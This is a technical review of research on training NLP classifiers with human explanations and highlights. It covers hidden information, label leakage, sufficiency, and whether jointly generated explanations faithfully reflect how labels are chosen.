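*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) gives a more general answer by dividing the uses of explanations into three roles. An explanation is a target if the model learns to produce it, as in joint training. It is a prior if it favours some parameter values over others, as in regularisation. It is an input if the model reads it before predicting the label.

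In any of these roles, an explanation can help only if it supplies something the model would otherwise struggle to work out. Hase and Bansal describe this as hidden information, meaning facts or instructions that determine the label but aren't stated in the text. Their condition is that the model can infer this information better from the text and explanation together than from the text alone.

They built an artificial task to test the idea. Each example is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and one of them begins

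962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, …

The label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation, (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), means that in any sequence beginning with 962, the numbers to compare are 80 and 40 if the second number is 1, or 17 and 27 if it is 2. The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different opening numbers, so each rule had only ten examples.

Without explanations, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, classified about 62% of sequences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Hase and Bansal then added a second network that searched the training set for relevant explanations and gave them to the classifier along with each new sequence. This network could never retrieve a sequence's own explanation, yet accuracy rose to over 98%. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%.

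The benefit depended on the rules being hard to infer. When there were only a few opening numbers, and so hundreds of examples of each rule, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as when it received the rule directly. Similarly, a text classifier with 25,000 labelled film reviews can learn from the labels alone that "enchanting" is praise, but one with 60 aviation reports has little chance of learning which few words in a long report decide the label. Highlights have helped most in the second case.

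Explanations were less effective at keeping the model from using shortcuts. In one version of the task, both pairs of numbers always gave the same answer in training but often gave different answers in the test. The model then scored about 75%, which is what it would get by using both pairs, even when it was given the right explanations. Ludan and colleagues had more success against planted shortcuts, but their explanations were in English, which GPT-3 could already interpret. RoBERTa had to learn what the five numbers meant from the training data, which it couldn't do when both pairs always gave the same answer.

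On real text, retrieval made no significant difference. Hase and Bansal tried e-SNLI and two relation extraction datasets, SemEval and TACRED, at several training sizes. The nine changes in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, whereas doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.3 points. SemEval and TACRED were weak tests because they had only 203 and 169 explanations. e-SNLI has an explanation for every pair, but retrieval probably didn't help there because RoBERTa could already infer the information in the explanations.

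Hase and Bansal list five more conditions, all about retrieval, such as whether the search network can find relevant explanations. Joint training doesn't need these, but it has a different difficulty because the encoder has to store the hidden information in its parameters during training. In the number task, the encoder would have to memorise four numbers for each of the 500 opening numbers, and the experiments don't show whether it could.

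### Highlights as the only input

A direct way to test whether highlights contain useful information is to hide the rest of the text. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on full texts from three datasets and then tested it on only the words that people had highlighted. The first two columns of figures in the table show the results. The last two show the results when a model selected the words instead.

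| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human highlights only | Model trained on highlights, plain version | Model trained on highlights, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

In MultiRC, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. In one passage, Susan phones her five friends to invite them to a party, and the question is how many people she called. A model that chose which words to use rejected the correct answer, "5", but accepted it when given only the sentences a person had highlighted.

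The highlights did not always help. When BERT saw only the highlight, it got 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong, but it would have got only 27% of those right with the full text. The highlights therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all examples. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 13%, which accounts for the six-point gain.

On MultiRC, removing highlighted words reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words, and human highlights stopped being better than the full text once about 40% of their words were missing. FEVER and e-SNLI highlights could lose fewer words. Even among those that led BERT to the right answer, accuracy fell below the full-text level once about 10% of the highlighted words were missing for FEVER and about 3% for e-SNLI. A model that predicts e-SNLI highlights with ordinary accuracy is therefore unlikely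 to gain from reading only the predicted words.

The last two columns show a supervised explain-then-predict model, in which one BERT selects the words that a second BERT uses to predict the label. Its training loss has the same two parts as in joint training, but at test time the label depends on the predicted highlight. Its plain version did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets.

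Carton and colleagues then tried four changes:

- They gave highlighted words up to five times as much weight in the explanation loss, so that the model would miss fewer of them.
- They selected whole sentences instead of single words, on the two datasets with longer texts.
- They marked the selected words for the second BERT instead of hiding the others.
- They dropped the explanation loss for any highlight that didn't lead the second BERT to the right label, which they called selective supervision.

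The best versions used some or all of the first three changes and beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. All three gains may be slightly overstated, since each comes from the best of 36 or 72 combinations of settings.

Selective supervision, which filters out unhelpful rationales, didn't help. The best model with it was 0.2 points worse than the best without it on MultiRC, 0.9 worse on FEVER and 1.3 worse on e-SNLI. It made the model worse at predicting both good and bad rationales, possibly because it left fewer to learn from.

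The extra weight on highlighted words would be easy to use in joint training, because it changes only the explanation loss:

L_explanation = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1 + w·aⱼ) · ℓⱼ

Here aⱼ is the human annotation (0 or 1) for token j, ℓⱼ is the tagging head's loss on that token, and w is the extra weight. In the example of the blond child, 14 tokens have a 0 and two have a 1. With w = 4, the two highlighted words together count for 10 and the rest for 14, so the encoder can no longer achieve a low loss by ignoring them. Averaging the tagging head's scores over each sentence would be just as simple. Neither change has been tested in a model with a shared encoder, though, and the reason for them is weaker there, because the label head in joint training always has access to the whole text and the classifier can still use a word that the tagging head misses.

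### Highlights that give away the label

On e-SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 73.9% when it was given only the highlighted words, but its training had included no texts with most of their words missing. When Carton and colleagues also trained it on highlighted words alone, its accuracy on such texts came close to 100%, well above its accuracy on full sentences.

The probable cause is label leakage, where the rationale reveals the label in a way unrelated to the reasons for it. The annotation rules for e-SNLI allowed highlights in the premise for every label except "neutral", so any highlighted word there rules out "neutral". A model trained on highlighted words can learn this rule without understanding either sentence.

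In joint training, leakage can still waste the annotators' work, even though it can't inflate test accuracy. The tagging head can mark "blond" in the premise only after the encoder has detected that the pair isn't neutral, which is already part of the label task. To that extent, e-SNLI highlights resemble the label-coded highlights that didn't help BERT. This may be one reason why joint training and regularisation have both produced such small gains on this dataset.

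Camburu and colleagues showed with a hypothesis-only model that the sentences in e-SNLI also leak their labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that negation and vague wording often go with particular labels in the original sentence pairs. A classifier can use this kind of leak at test time, so the leak does raise accuracy and leaves less for an explanation to add.

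### Are sufficient highlights the useful ones?

If a highlight contains all the evidence for a label, it ought to be a good one to learn from. Kamp and colleagues tested this assumption with a standard measure called sufficiency:

sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | highlighted words only)

A value of 0 means that the classifier is just as confident without the rest of the text. If its confidence is 0.9 with the full text and 0.3 with the highlight, the value is 0.6, and the highlight is leaving out something important. (A *low* value therefore means a sufficient highlight.)

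They compared sufficiency with two other measures on six datasets and four models: how much attention regularisation improved the labels, and how well a separate tagging model could learn to predict the highlights. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient highlights tended to gain more from regularisation, but with only six datasets the correlation of −0.49 could easily be due to chance. The other models showed little or no relationship. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well the tagging model learned.

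For single texts the pattern was reversed, and classifiers were more accurate on those with the least sufficient highlights. In most of the models, this gap was widest on the tasks where regularisation had helped most. Kamp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measure captures the influence of the surrounding text. But this is partly arithmetic, because the measure depends on whether the classifier labelled the full text correctly. A value above 0.5 is possible only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes its answer right. With two labels, a value below −0.5 is possible only if its answer is wrong.

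In the study, sufficiency did not predict how well a model learned to predict highlights or how much using them improved its labels. Joint training depends on both steps, although the study didn't include joint training itself.

In the HateXplain hate speech data, Kamp and colleagues compared the words that at least one annotator had marked in a post with the words that every annotator had marked. The larger set improved label prediction more in three of the four models and by the same amount in the fourth. ModernBERT, for instance, gained 22% in F1 with the larger set and 14% with the smaller one. This agrees with the finding on MultiRC that missing words do more damage than extra ones.

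### What to measure before paying for annotation

The easiest check, which requires no rationales, is to train the classifier on a quarter, half and all of the existing labels and see whether accuracy is still rising. If it has levelled off, the classifier has probably already learned most of what explanations could add. If it is rising steeply, rationales may help, but so will more labels, and a fair comparison must give both the same annotation time.

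Carton and colleagues' test needs only a small batch of highlights. The developer runs the trained classifier on the highlighted words alone and compares its accuracy with its accuracy on the full texts. A clear improvement, as on MultiRC, is a good sign. A drop is harder to interpret, because the classifier may just be unused to fragments. Training it on fragments as well removes that problem but lets it exploit leakage, so the value of the highlights probably lies between the two results.

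The batch can't be too small. If highlights correct 13% of the answers and make 7% wrong, as on MultiRC, then 100 texts would give about 13 corrections and 7 new errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 400 texts the numbers would be about 51 and 28, a clear difference. For a project that expects to label only a few hundred texts, this test would take as much work as the annotation it is meant to justify.

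Leakage is easier to detect. A developer can replace every word with the same symbol, keep the pattern of 0s and 1s, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the pattern. If it does much better than guessing, the annotation rules probably differ between labels, and it is better to fix them before collecting more annotations. For free text, a developer can train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, but a good explanation often reveals the label for legitimate reasons. A more careful method, *RORA* (2024), finds the words in an explanation that give the label away, creates altered versions of them, and trains an evaluation model that doesn't depend on those words. Simpler scores can rank an explanation that merely restates the label above one that a person wrote.

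Human ratings of explanation quality cannot replace these tests. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) examines written explanations in five datasets, including e-SNLI, and concludes that they can improve a model's predictions even where earlier raters had judged them poor.

The most informative pilot is a small version of the real experiment with a control added. The developer trains the same joint model several times on each of three datasets: labels only, labels with the real highlights, and labels with the same number of randomly chosen words highlighted in each text. For free-text explanations, the control can pair each example with an explanation written for another example with the same label. This keeps the stock phrases and the wording that reveals the label but removes everything specific to the text. If the real explanations do no better than the control, buying more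 of them is unlikely to be worthwhile, even if both beat training on labels alone.

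## Does the generated explanation describe how the label was chosen?

A jointly trained model can give a reason with each label, and people may use that reason to decide whether to trust the label. For example, if a program recommends home care and its explanation mentions a symptom the caller doesn't have, a nurse might overrule it. Overruling it for that reason only makes sense if the explanation describes what led the program to its recommendation.

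Jacovi and Goldberg drew the usual distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates it. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness comes in degrees.

Joint training does not reward faithful explanations. The explanation loss compares the model's explanation with an annotator's explanation of a human decision. Suppose a person labels a review "negative" because it criticises the acting, while the classifier relies on the low star rating in the text. An explanation about the acting then has a low loss, even though it does not describe how the classifier chose the label.

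A shared encoder doesn't solve this problem, because the two heads can use different parts of the same vector. For example, an encoder might turn each review into two numbers. The first is 1 for a high star rating and −1 for a low one, and the second is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism. The label head could then use only the rating, while the explanation head uses only the wording.

| Review | Shared vector | Label | Explanation |
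|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping film. 9/10 | (1, 1) | Positive | The reviewer found the film gripping. |
| A dull film. 2/10 | (−1, −1) | Negative | The reviewer found the film dull. |
| A gripping film. 2/10 | (−1, 1) | Negative | The reviewer found the film gripping. |

Ratings and wording agree in most reviews, so this model's labels and explanations would usually agree too. A reader could tell that the wording has no effect on the label only from an unusual case like the last row, where the rating and the wording disagree.

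Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee plausible explanations either. When the joint model that Camburu and colleagues built for e-SNLI predicted the right label, only about a third of its explanations were correct.

### Do labels and explanations depend on the same things?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked for a connection between a model's labels and its explanations. They trained T5 on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E to write a label followed by an explanation. They were concerned that such a large model might learn both tasks well without using any shared information.

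In one test, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors of the input words. If the noise ruined the explanations but not the labels, or the reverse, the two were unlikely to depend on the same computation. They judged the explanations by how much they improved the accuracy of another model that also had the original input.

On the first version of CoS-E, both outputs were fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15 and had broken down by 20. At 15, T5 still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it produced fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets led to the same conclusion.

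This is weak evidence of a connection. Two unrelated models would also fail if noise made their input unreadable, and the two-number model above could easily pass this test. T5 also writes its explanation after the label, so a garbled label can directly make the explanation worse.

In the other, more demanding test, the researchers used gradients to score how much each input word mattered to the label and, separately, to the explanation. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to one output, retrained the model, and measured the effect on the other output. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered most to the label. Masking the words that mattered most to the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did.

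This test should detect the two-number model, in which the star rating matters only to the label. But Wiegreffe and colleagues required only a notable difference from random masking, in at least one direction, so a partial overlap is enough to pass. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise these thresholds as too loose. Separate models for the label and the explanation would probably also overlap somewhat, since "blond" and "brown" matter to almost any task about the blond child. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

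### Is a pipeline more faithful?

In an explain-then-predict pipeline, the label depends on the explanation by design. Wiegreffe and colleagues built one from two T5 models. The first generated the explanation, and the second predicted the label from that explanation alone, plus the answer choices for CoS-E. The table compares the pipeline's accuracy with that of the joint model and of T5 trained on labels alone.

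| Dataset | Labels only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E, later version | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The pipeline was 10 to 11 points less accurate than the joint model on commonsense questions, but less than two points behind on e-SNLI, where explanations nearly always reveal the label. When an explanation reveals the label, the model that wrote it has in effect already chosen the label, and the pipeline doesn't show how it made that choice.

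The argument for joint models is that an explanation generated with the label can draw on the label and the computation behind it, whereas a pipeline generates the explanation before it predicts a label. However, the joint model was four to six points less accurate on CoS-E than T5 trained on labels alone.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues compared joint and separate T5 models in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In the separate designs, the label model received both the input and the explanation. The researchers inserted words that changed the predicted label, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words.

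One premise described a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model's prediction changed to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

The table shows the percentage of test examples for which they found this kind of unfaithful explanation. Some designs generated the explanation for a particular label, and others generated it without a label.

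| Dataset | No label supplied: joint | No label supplied: separate | Label supplied: joint | Label supplied: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 34.6 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E | 51.1 | 59.0 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| ComVE | 48.2 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 51.9 |

The joint models did better in all six comparisons, partly because the inserted words usually changed their labels less often. Among the examples whose label did change, the joint models did better in only four of the six comparisons.

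A further test turned each explanation into a new input and checked whether the model still predicted the same label. On e-SNLI, it found about 8% of the joint models' explanations unfaithful, compared with 9% to 10% of the separate models'. On ComVE, the joint models did worse, at 37% and 40%, compared with 23% and 29% for the separate models. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that no design was consistently more faithful. Their percentages aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness, because an explanation can leave out the inserted word and still give another genuine reason.

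### Reason2Decide

A joint model is usually trained to explain the correct label, but at test time it has to explain its own prediction. It therefore isn't trained to explain wrong predictions. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) changed this part of training to try to make labels and explanations agree.

Their T5 model first learns only to write explanations. It then learns to predict labels as well, with a weighted average of the two losses like the one Camburu and colleagues used. The weight on the label loss rises from 0 to 0.7 over the first 5% of this stage. After that, the explanation task increasingly uses the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. The share of predicted labels reaches 90% about three-fifths of the way through and stays there.

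The main test used notes that nurses wrote during calls to a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. The model chose one of 12 recommendations, ranging from home care to the emergency department. It trained on about 171,000 notes, with explanations written by a language model. Another language model, Qwen-3-8B, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 2,000 generated explanations supported the predicted recommendation.

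The table compares Reason2Decide with Distilling Step-by-Step, the joint training method from Hsieh and colleagues. The researchers chose the final version of each model by its F1 score on validation data.

| T5 parameters | Macro-F1: labels only | Macro-F1: Distilling Step-by-Step | Macro-F1: Reason2Decide | Agreement: Distilling Step-by-Step | Agreement: Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
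| 77 million | 52.7 | 52.1 | 55.9 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| 250 million | 57.1 | 54.5 | 59.9 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| 800 million | 56.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 4.19 | 4.43 |

Both the labels and their agreement with the explanations improved at every size. One note described an infant who kept gasping for air. Distilling Step-by-Step recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours, but its explanation called for immediate evaluation. Reason2Decide recommended the emergency department and gave a matching explanation.

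The benefits were smaller on biomedical questions. On PubMedQA, which has 70,000 training questions, Reason2Decide beat training on labels alone by 0.7 to 2.8 points. It beat Distilling Step-by-Step at two model sizes and matched it at the third. On BioASQ, it did better than both methods with the two smaller models, but slightly worse than training on labels alone with the largest. The BioASQ test set had only 82 questions, so these results are very uncertain.

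Hasan and colleagues also tried explanations that the nurses had written, using the smallest model and 12% of the triage data. Distilling Step-by-Step scored 48.0 with them, slightly below the 48.8 from labels alone, while Reason2Decide scored 50.8. Reason2Decide's first stage still used machine-written explanations, so its gain didn't come only from the nurses' explanations.

Agreement may have improved mainly because the model predicted more labels correctly, so explanations for the correct label matched its predictions more often. The switch to predicted labels may not have caused the improvement, because the target is still the explanation for the correct label even when the predicted label is wrong. If the model predicts "home care" for the gasping infant, training rewards it for writing that the infant needs immediate evaluation. This teaches the model to disregard a wrong label rather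 than justify it.

An experiment with the 250-million-parameter model is consistent with this. Without the switch to predicted labels, macro-F1 on the triage notes fell from 59.9 to 57.3, while the explanations' BLEU score hardly changed, from 22.7 to 22.6. The researchers didn't report agreement for this version. Leaving out the first stage lowered macro-F1 to 58.3.

### Linking the explainer to the classifier

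In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) compared an explainer that has access to the classifier's internal vector with one that doesn't. Their data consist of 488 premise-hypothesis pairs, and all four annotators labelled and explained most of them. The classifier predicts each annotator's labels from the text, the annotator's identity, and details such as age and education. A T5-based explainer then tries to write the explanation that annotator would have written.

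The unlinked explainer receives the text, a description of the annotator, and the classifier's probabilities written out as numbers. For the linked explainer, a small network converts the classifier's internal vector into extra input for T5. The linked explainer's output was closer in meaning to the annotators' explanations (a similarity score of 53.4, compared with 51.0) but slightly less similar in wording (24.0, compared with 24.5). With only 50 pairs in the test set and no significance tests, these differences may be due to chance.

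Sarumi and colleagues also report that the labels improved greatly, from a macro-F1 of 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations to 92.3 with the unlinked explainer and 93.9 with the linked one. They credit the explanations. But they froze the classifier while training the linked explainer, and no gradient passes from the unlinked explainer to the classifier, so learning to explain can't have improved the classifier in either case. The improvement must come from something else, such as a change in how they trained the classifier or scored its labels.

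The paper's "faithfulness" measure compares the generated explanation with the annotator's, so it measures how well the model imitates a person. A classifier that relied on a shortcut could score just as well. T5 receives the classifier's vector through the link, but it may make little use of the parts that determined the label. A simple check would be to swap in the vector from a different pair and see whether the explanation changes.

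### What agreement proves

If an explanation contradicts its label, it can't be a faithful account of how the label was chosen. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, as in the case of the gasping infant. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two separate computations trained on the same data can give matching answers.

Agreement can also depend on which outputs a developer compares. *CLSGen* gives each label both as a probability and in words, and its explanation matched the written label in at least 95% of cases on all three tasks. But on the two tasks that involved predicting whether patients would die after leaving hospital, the written label and the label derived from the probability agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.61. A doctor could therefore see an explanation that fits the written label but not the probability. Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off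 used to turn probabilities into labels, since the two outputs ranked patients much more consistently.

Explanations can also match predictions that are wrong. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text that explains its verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, a separate classifier could recover it from the explanation in 97.8% of cases, even with the words "AI" and "human" removed.

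Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either, because its internal vectors can contain the right information even when its explanation doesn't. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained language models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check. An extra head learned to predict the result of the check from the model's internal vectors for the explanation. In a task about computer code, this head reached 98.6% accuracy and the claims were correct, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

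Intervening in the computation gives stronger evidence. In an artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the explanation's internal vectors, which changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the extra head. This shows that the claim depended on those vectors, but not that the explanation's words described them accurately. For highlights, a developer can use a simpler intervention, deleting the marked words and checking whether the label changes.

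Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of free-text explanations, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The computations that produce an answer and its explanation might not share parameters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to train models to give faithful explanations. Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, added faithfulness as a training signal to a joint model that selects sentences as its explanation, using copies of the text with the unselected sentences masked. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained Llama models to prefer explanations that depend on the same input words as the answer. The explanations and answers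 then agreed more closely, with no loss of accuracy, but the gains didn't carry over to a different way of measuring word importance. Ferreira and colleagues similarly found that attention regularisation mainly improved the measure used in training.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) fine-tunes a model on the results of experiments that measure how changes to the input affect that model's output. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the influence the model predicted and the actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. Training for faithfulness can conflict with learning from human rationales. A faithful explanation from the two-number model would mention the star rating, and the explanation loss would penalise it for differing from what the annotator wrote.
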